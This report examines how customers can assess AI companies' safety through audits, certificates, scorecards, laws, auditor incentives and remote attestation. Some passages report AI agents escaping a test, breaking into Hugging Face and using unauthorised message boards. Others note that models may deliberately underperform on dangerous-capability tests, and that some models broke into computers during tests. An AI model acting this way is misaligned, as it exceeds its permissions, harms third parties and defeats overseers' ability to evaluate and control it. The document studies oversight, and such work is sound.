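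Apple's privacy labels give some evidence of how people behave outside surveys. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to list the data each app collects, in a standard format that people can see before downloading the app. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such labels at the time. They estimated that weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% after its label appeared. The fall was larger for apps that intruded more on privacy and for apps with close substitutes.

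This is better evidence than a survey would provide that ordinary people can respond to a label, but most of these labels disclosed something unfavorable. A fall in downloads after a developer discloses that its app collects data does not show that people would seek out an AI company with a good audit. Apple also made the labels compulsory, so users did not have to work out what a missing label meant.

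Developers filled in Apple's App Store privacy labels themselves, and Apple told users that it had not verified the answers. In 2022 Simon Koch and colleagues recorded the data that 1,687 apps sent over the internet. At least 276 of them, about one in six, sent data that their labels did not declare. Users could not see this, so an honest developer could lose downloads to a rival that collected the same data and denied it. AI companies would also be tempted to make false claims if customers rewarded safety labels that the companies wrote themselves.

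Customers do not have to understand the evidence if they trust someone who does. Dranove and Jin mention the conventional view that good reviews in *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, were critical to the success of Japanese cars in the United States in the 1970s. Readers could compare the magazine's ratings even though few could have assessed a car's engineering. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect clear public comparisons of AI models to increase the share of buyers who reward reliability. A magazine could rate a chatbot's answers, but it would need the company's permission to rate how well the company guards its models.

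## What can outside auditors check at an AI company today?

An AI company can already hire outsiders to test a model for a few weeks, read internal documents and report their findings. No audit can yet rule out that a company is hiding a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 and thought the top two were not yet feasible.

An audit in this sense requires deep access to non-public information. Auditors might check how much computing power a company used to train a model, or compare its practices with a law, industry best practice or its own safety policy. A researcher who tests the public version of ChatGPT may find serious faults, but is not auditing OpenAI.

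The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deleting important files, theft of models or data, and harms that develop through use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It leaves out broader changes to society, so a customer could not learn from even the most thorough audit whether people will lose their jobs to AI. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and those organisations would probably get more work if developers accepted the proposal.

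### Why audit the whole company?

Suppose auditors test the main chatbot of Larkspur, the invented company from earlier examples, and find nothing wrong. Larkspur may still have a stronger model that only its engineers use, or a version with fewer safeguards for one large customer. Next month it may loosen a filter or let the chatbot read people's email. The model may behave well in conversation but do damage inside an agent that takes a long series of actions. Thieves might copy the model from a badly guarded server and run it without safeguards.

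In each case customers would be wrong to draw conclusions about Larkspur from the auditors' correct findings about the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error". Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If Larkspur cannot account for a large part of its computing power, it may have trained an undisclosed model, or it may just keep poor records. Auditors also need to know who can delay a launch, and whether the people who wrote the safety documents had a reason to make them look good.

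### What are the four levels?

At a higher level, the auditors see more, take longer and trust the company less. The costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and most problems elsewhere in it | $300,000–$600,000 |
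| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some inner workings of key systems, test logs, safety documents and staff | Secret projects and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

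At AAL-1, auditors can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and run their own tests on the unfiltered system. They take the company's written statements largely on trust. After three weeks, they might conclude that they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but a more skilled tester or a longer test might have found such evidence.

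At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, which can expose a developer that published only its best results. They ask staff how the company decides whether to release a model and compare the answers with its written policy. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

AAL-3 auditors could examine anything, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 would also require evidence from the hardware. It is meant for when nobody will trust the company, such as when checking whether American and Chinese developers are keeping to an agreement between their governments.

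By these estimates, the auditor's fee looks like a poor excuse for refusing an audit. If Larkspur makes $12 a month on each subscriber, about 4,200 people staying away for a year would cost it $600,000, the top estimate for AAL-1. About 7,000 would cost it $1 million. Any delayed launches and repairs would add to the auditor's fee.

### How far have developers got?

In December 2025, the most thorough outside assessments reached only AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues cite an early example in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Most outside testers had no more access than an ordinary user. They focused on what models could do and paid little attention to how companies made decisions. Some developers did not name their outside testers.

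OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. Each had the expertise to find faults in the other's work, but also a conflict of interest. A company gains if its rival looks careless, but it may also go easy on a rival that is about to publish an assessment of the company's own models.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for those with the most advanced systems. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. It is therefore reasonable for a campaign in December 2026 to demand AAL-2 from OpenAI, but not AAL-4, since OpenAI could truthfully reply that nobody knows how to do it yet.

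### What do existing certificates cover?

On its sales page, a company is more likely to mention ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 or AIUC-1 than an assurance level. None of the three shows whether an AI developer is safe overall.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the criteria | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | The American accountants' professional body | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |
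| Who issues the result | A certification firm | An accounting firm | The company behind the standard, after an outside audit |
| What they inspect | How an organisation manages its AI | Controls that protect a service and its data | An AI agent's safeguards and behaviour |
| Examples of holders | Anthropic; some Google, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services | OpenAI, Anthropic | ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents |
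| What it does not establish | That a particular model is safe | That a model behaves safely | That the developer of the underlying model is careful |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard, which means it covers the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to manage its AI. Auditors check whether the company assesses the risks of its AI, assigns people to deal with them and corrects its mistakes. The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give someone planning an attack, so a company can comply and still accept a risk that most of its customers would not.

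Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had the certificate. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, issued it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have it for particular services, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the service they are paying for.

SOC 2 is older and has a narrower purpose. An accountant examines how a company protects a service, and can add checks on whether the service stays available, processes data correctly and keeps information confidential or private. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, so it is much more useful. Companies normally show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so most subscribers can't read it.

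A good SOC 2 report gives a business some reason to trust a chatbot with its documents. It doesn't establish that the chatbot gives correct answers, or that the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. It may also leave out the computers the developer uses to train its next model, if they aren't part of the service the accountant examined.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what an AI product does. Its requirements include protecting data, resisting attacks, avoiding harmful or invented answers and keeping people accountable for mistakes. Its quarterly retests are an advantage over yearly visits, because a company can change an agent several times in a year. The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents, and two of its staff contributed to the assurance-level proposal.

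AIUC-1 certifies an AI agent, which may run on another company's unaudited model. It is therefore more useful to a business choosing an agent than to a subscriber who wants to know whether OpenAI is careful.

Desai suggests that buyers find out who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. An assessor who helped design the safeguards, for instance, is partly judging their own work. If a company advertises a certificate but will not answer these questions, buyers learn little from it.

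### What can scorecards show without access?

Outsiders can score a company without its permission by using what it has already published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing where its training data came from or how much computing power it used. The researchers invite companies to submit information, but in 2025 they gathered it themselves for those that did not.

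| Score out of 100 | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

All four companies in the table scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. But the researchers also changed many of the indicators and added several secretive companies, so the fall in the average exaggerates how much disclosure declined. IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a company could get a high score if it chose to. The index measures disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company that published an alarming account of its training data would score higher than one that handled its data well but didn't disclose how.

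In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts grade AI companies on their conduct. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic rose from a C to a C+, OpenAI from a D+ to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Meta from an F to a D−. In December 2025, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

The institute changed its questions and some of its experts between editions, so these small rises may not mean much. Both trends could still be real, because a company can write better safety policies while telling the public less about how it builds its models.

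There is no good evidence that a low score has driven customers away from an AI company. OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and ChatGPT kept growing. IBM's transparency score of 95 did not make its models popular with the public. Anthropic got the best safety grades and grew very quickly, but it also released models that people wanted for their work.

Growth in the whole market could hide a modest loss of subscribers. Researchers could look for such a loss in the card data they used to study subscriptions. They could check whether cancellations rose in the weeks after a company got a bad grade, compared with a rival whose grade had not changed. The effect would probably be small, because subscribers have to hear about the grade before they can act on it.

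Scorecards may be more useful to campaigners as a source of demands. A campaign could pick five indicators that OpenAI failed and ask it to publish the missing information, instead of calling on it to be "more transparent". Anyone could later check whether OpenAI had published the information, but not whether it was true.

### What does the law require?

Illinois has gone further than the other American states. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, a law the state passed in 2026 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It also sets rules on what auditors can see and what companies must publish about the results. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it annually and issue a report before they release a new or modified frontier model.

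California and Virginia have focused on regulating the auditors. One new California law sets up working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. Another creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors. These laws could make worthless audits harder to sell, but they do not require developers to get a rigorous audit. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills, so it may be optimistic about what they will achieve.

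Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans. Brundage and colleagues compared these laws with the risks an audit should cover. They found that the laws fully covered information security, partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour, and did not cover emotional dependence or similar harms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers the first three risks and partly covers emotional dependence and similar harms.

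The federal government has made proposals but has not passed a comparable law. A bipartisan draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the same week in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By late September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

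Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May to let government experts test their models before release. The companies may give the government versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model could do if those safeguards failed. The tests mainly cover national security, so a company could do well in them and still mishandle its customers' data.

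Buyers also can't easily learn what a federal review involves. In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged Trump to publish it. Without the criteria, customers can't tell what it means that a model has been reviewed.

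### What did the companies promise the White House?

The White House accord of 29 September asks for most of what an auditor would want to see, but leaves the companies to fill in the details. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the two-page text that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Each company should:

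- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this

The accord covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also calls on companies to make sure their models don't break into other people's computers, as models from three of the signatories had done during tests. It states that governments may eventually want to write these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

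Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The dates the companies agreed in December support this objection. According to Stan, the minimum internal standards for their technical controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has written its own standards for the auditor to apply.

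The accord could still help campaigners, because asking a company how it will keep a promise is much easier than persuading it to make one. Nothing in the accord prevents a signatory from choosing AAL-2, naming the auditor and publishing most of the report.

### What could a buyer still ask for?

The Illinois law requires an annual audit, so buyers gain little by simply asking for one. They have more to gain by asking for a deeper audit, or for one that covers issues outside the law's focus on catastrophic risk, such as privacy or the effects of chatbots on vulnerable people. They could also ask companies to tell customers everywhere what the auditors could not examine.

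Promising customers an audit would also be a safeguard in case the law changes. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. If it succeeded, Illinois might no longer be able to require audits, but a developer that had promised its customers an audit would have to break that promise publicly to avoid one.

Buyers should also ask when an audit's conclusions expire. If an audit takes three months and Larkspur releases a new model every two months, the report will describe a model that Larkspur has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing different parts of a company at different intervals. Culture and decision-making change slowly enough for a yearly or half-yearly review, with a new one after a major release or serious accident. Software would have to monitor the live service's settings continuously, because the company can change them at any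 time. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

More frequent audits would not solve the problem if the tests are poor. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that measure what assessors intend remain notoriously difficult to build. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Auditors have to develop a new test each time models gain a new ability, and they often cannot start until they have access to the model.

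Even a well-designed test can miss rare problems. Suppose auditors try 300 times to get instructions for a cyberattack from a chatbot and fail every time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the auditors cannot confidently rule out a success rate just under 1%. At that rate, almost 10,000 of a million similar attempts by criminals would succeed. This estimate assumes that the criminals are no more inventive than the auditors.

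A subscriber could ask an AI company for an AAL-2 audit by a named auditor, a public summary that lists what the auditor could not see, and a new check whenever the company releases a major model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each agree or refuse, and customers would know which had refused.

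## Can a certificate be trusted when the company pays for it?

An AI company that hires an auditor usually decides what the auditor may examine, how much to pay it and whether to hire it again. An auditor that reports a serious fault may therefore lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Suppose an auditor expects to make $1 million in profit from Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, over the next few years, and discovers that Larkspur skipped some safety tests. If the auditor leaves this out of its report, it keeps the client but has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost it $10 million in lost business. Its expected loss is 5% × $10 million = $500,000, which is less than the $1 million profit, so an auditor who cared only about money would leave out the skipped tests.

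Most auditors also care about doing the job properly, and few would invent a result. But they can give in to this pressure without lying, by agreeing to examine less or by describing a fault more mildly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

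### Why might an honest certifier reveal so little?

A truthful certifier can still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that a certifier without competitors may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

For example, suppose companies sell products worth between $0 and $100 to a buyer, spread evenly across that range, and only the certifier can tell them apart. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, the weaker companies will not pay for certification. The most profitable fee is $25, which only the better half of companies will pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 across all companies.

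Now suppose the certifier gives every company that pays the same certificate, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless. Certified products are worth $50 on average, so every company will pay up to $50 for a certificate. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers cannot tell the best product from the worst. If some products were harmful, the certifier would earn the most by refusing only those, which explains the minimal standard.

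Buyers rarely treat every uncertified product as worthless, so the example exaggerates. But many real labels give little detail. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keep exact results confidential. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while its compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy the appliance uses.

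*Strategic certification and provision of quality* finds that sellers still have a reason to improve their products when a certifier reveals only part of what it knows, though a weaker one than if buyers knew everything.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. This result holds in a model where certifiers tell the truth and buyers know how much each certificate reveals. If auditors compete to please the companies they inspect, the most lenient one may get the business.

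### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay themselves. A factory could not keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that many auditors were not taking all the required measurements.

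Working with the regulator, the researchers put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years, choosing them at random:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

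Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

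The factories under the new rules also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did mainly when the factories expected serious punishment.

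The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But auditors started reporting higher pollution when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. Measuring smoke a second time is also easier than establishing whether an AI developer looked hard enough for dangerous abilities.

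### Why do weak companies want weak seals?

Websites that paid for a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than websites without one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied the seal, issued by TRUSTe (now TrustArc), using about half a million popular sites. He judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

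Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A test address entered on one certified site received 485 emails a week from many different senders. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had required no changes in response.

For example, suppose the seal costs $8,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's highest fee. A famous shop might gain $5,000 a year from it, because customers already trust the shop. An obscure site that sells its visitors' addresses might gain $50,000, so only the obscure site has a reason to pay. That site would not apply to a stricter certifier that required it to give up the $60,000 a year it makes from selling addresses.

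A seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites, so seeing it should have made shoppers more suspicious. Shoppers had probably learned to trust the seal from early members such as Microsoft. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the members in January 2006 did.

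TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, the seal could still be uninformative, since a site might only have had to rewrite its privacy policy. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests covered junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules mostly did not. Another is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But shoppers probably didn't know that a site could send them large amounts of junk mail and still qualify for the seal.

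A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more carefully. Only three of the 287 sites that held it failed, but these numbers are too small to show that its holders were better than average. BBBOnLine was slow to approve applicants, attracted few of them and eventually closed to new ones. A strict certifier can therefore lose to a lax one even when its certificates are more informative. An AI company that has skipped its safety tests would likewise gain most from a certificate that doesn't cover those tests.

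### Who pays the people who check AI developers?

METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, is more independent than TRUSTe was. It is funded by donations, and its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees. It does accept free access to their models, which it needs for its work.

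Other evaluators are in a weaker position. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small and could come to depend on money from the companies they assess. For some evaluators, losing access to developers can matter as much as losing money. But Buck writes in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that being shut out would be a nuisance for Redwood Research, the AI safety group where he works, and would not threaten its survival.

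Developers mostly decide when outside evaluators can test their models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This can be sensible, since testing an unfinished model can waste time, but it also lets developers avoid inconvenient tests.

Evaluators' right to publish varies. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read confidential evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. According to Buck, METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies, because companies share less when an assessor will use the information to rank them. The report could therefore inform the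 public about industry-wide risks without helping a subscriber choose between ChatGPT and Claude.

OpenAI set narrower terms for an investigation that summer. In July it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

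OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators stated that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. But Redwood Research (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI ruled out several questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach had gone. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but almost all of the investigators' data came from one week in July.

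The investigators disclosed these limits, which do not make the findings wrong. But under such limits, an evaluator can take no money, write what it believes and still leave the most damaging questions unanswered. OpenAI could also choose a different evaluator for the next investigation, or not choose one at all.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three of its safety researchers. It first told the Wall Street Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

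The researchers disagree. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

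Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true if, for example, Korbak had permission to talk to METR but not to share a particular document. A company that lets in evaluators still has to keep some secrets, including ones that would help thieves steal its models.

The dismissals could weaken future audits even if OpenAI followed its rules. Auditors rely on employees to tell them which documents to ask for and where the official account is incomplete. If employees do not know exactly what they may tell an evaluator, their safest choice is to say very little. The researchers said they feared that the company's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

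Buyers could ask a company to publish the rules on what its employees may tell auditors, and to promise not to punish anyone for following them. The company could still dismiss someone who leaked a secret outside those rules. An independent person would need to hear disputes, because otherwise the company would decide whether it had kept its own promise.

### Which remedies would work?

Larkspur's auditor stood to gain $1 million by not reporting the missing tests, with an expected loss of only $500,000. The table uses invented figures to show how three changes could lead the auditor to report them.

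| Change | Gain from leaving the fault out | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1m | 5% | $10m | $0.5m |
| Random assignment and pooled fees | $0 | 5% | $10m | $0.5m |
| Rechecks | $1m | 20% | $10m | $2m |
| Auditor liability | $1m | 5% | $30m | $1.5m |

Random assignment removes an auditor's reward for being lenient, because pleasing Larkspur no longer brings in more work. Random assignment is harder in AI than in Gujarat because few firms could audit a leading developer, and some will already have worked for it. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

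Buyers could demand that Larkspur let an outside body choose its auditor from an approved list and keep that auditor for three years. But only a law could stop Larkspur from leaving the scheme after a bad report. Buyers could at least ask it to announce any change of auditor and publish the departing auditor's explanation.

Pooled fees stop a company from punishing its auditor by paying less. Developers could set up a pool voluntarily, but its managers would have to be independent of them. Otherwise, the managers might favour lenient auditors. Customers could also pay. If 100,000 subscribers each contributed $1 a month, they would raise $1.2 million a year, enough for a moderately deep audit at the lowest estimated price, but many subscribers would probably leave the paying to others. Under this arrangement, Larkspur would only have to give the auditor access.

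Rechecks are the most practical demand, because a company can agree to one without waiting for a new institution. Suppose an auditor reports 100 test results and has invented ten of them. If a second auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one invented result. Larkspur would have to keep a copy of the model exactly as the first auditor tested it. A recheck would not help if both auditors had agreed to ignore the same problem, so the second should also be able to question what the first left out.

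Accreditation, in which an outside body approves auditors, can exclude incompetent ones but does not remove the conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors needed official certification and still filed false reports. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to recent American proposals for AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, but the developers would typically choose and pay them. Connecticut has passed a law creating a trial scheme with up to five approved verifiers.

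Buyers can insist on an accredited auditor, meaning one whose competence an established body has checked. They can also insist on a list of the auditor's other business with the company. Making accreditation compulsory for all auditors requires a law.

Liability would make an auditor pay when its carelessness harms people who relied on its report. Edelman recommends it for the worst mistakes, and points out that TRUSTe's terms forbade users from relying on its certificates. A large business could negotiate the right to rely on an audit and to sue if the auditor was negligent, but ordinary subscribers would need legislators or the courts to give them that right. Too much liability could make auditors examine less or fill their reports with disclaimers, and a small non-profit might be unable to pay damages or might stop doing audits.

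Public auditors do not need a developer's business, and a law can give them access that no customer could negotiate. The EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries, according to interface, a European think tank. In the United States, the voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered in June can last up to a month before a model's release, according to Newsday (2026). But a government may have its own reasons to be lenient, such as wanting to use a model itself or to keep its country's companies ahead. A law that makes these reviews compulsory should therefore require the government to publish its criteria and as much of its findings as security allows.

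## Can an AI service prove how it is run?

Before a customer's phone sends a message, an AI company can prove to the phone which program will process it. Unlike an audit, this check can happen every time someone uses the service, but it covers much less. In December 2026, few chatbot subscribers had access to it.

Ordinary encryption protects a message while it travels to a chatbot and while it sits in storage. But the company's server has to decrypt the message before the model can answer it, and anyone with enough control over the server could then copy it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders generally have no way to check a company's promise not to keep such data. The company may also break the promise by accident, for example if engineers record thousands of requests while fixing a fault.

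### How does remote attestation work?

Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, promises to delete every conversation as soon as it has answered. It uses a server with protected hardware, which encrypts part of its memory so that even the staff who manage the server cannot read it. Remote attestation then takes four steps:

1. The hardware measures the software by running the code through a formula that produces a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the code would produce a completely different fingerprint.
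2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key inside the chip. The manufacturer vouches for the key, so an ordinary computer cannot forge the signature.
3. The customer's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved programs. Larkspur can add programs to the log but cannot remove one without outsiders noticing.
4. If the fingerprint is there, the phone encrypts the message so that only a server that passed the check can open it. Otherwise the phone sends nothing.

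The log makes it hard for Larkspur to secretly run a different program for one customer, such as a journalist. Phones would reject a program missing from the log, and researchers could see any program Larkspur added to it.

A fingerprint does not reveal what a program does, so someone still has to read the program, though a few experts can do this for everyone. They would normally read the source code, which is the version programmers write, but the hardware measures the version that computers run. To check that the second version came from the first, the experts have to rebuild the program from its source code and get exactly the same fingerprint. Even a date added to the file during the build can prevent a match.

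In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 products and projects that use protected hardware, and could not get a match for 105 of them (91%). In 88 cases the developers had not published the source code, something to compare it with, or either. The researchers matched ten of the other 27, but needed information from the developers for three of those. Most of the sample came from a list of open-source projects for one type of Intel hardware, so the failure rate for AI services may differ. But attestation is much less useful if nobody can connect the fingerprint to code that people have read.

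### What can outsiders check at Apple?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, such as summarising a long email. When it announced the service in 2024, Apple promised to use people's data only to answer their requests, to delete it afterwards and to make it inaccessible even to its own staff. Apple devices send data to a server only if the fingerprint of its software is in a public log. A relay run by another company also hides the device's internet address, which makes it harder to single out one person's requests.

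Outside researchers can download the software that Apple's servers run, start it on a Mac and modify it to look for leaks. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Amir (2026) reports one such payment to an outside researcher in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. Attestation would not normally expose a flaw like this, because the flawed program is the one Apple approved.

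*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the system done without Apple's help. The researchers confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published procedure, and that answers did not depend on a person's earlier requests. They also found that Apple's servers skipped some of the checks described in Apple's documents, but they did not find that Apple was keeping or reading anyone's data. Apple has published only part of the source code, and researchers cannot rebuild the software to see whether the fingerprints match. They have to work backwards from the version that computers run, which is slow and can miss things.

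People who use Private Cloud Compute still have to trust Apple in several ways. Apple can wait up to 90 days before publishing a new version of the software, so a bad version could handle people's data for weeks before anyone outside Apple could read its code. That version would still be in the log, so Apple could not later deny having approved it.

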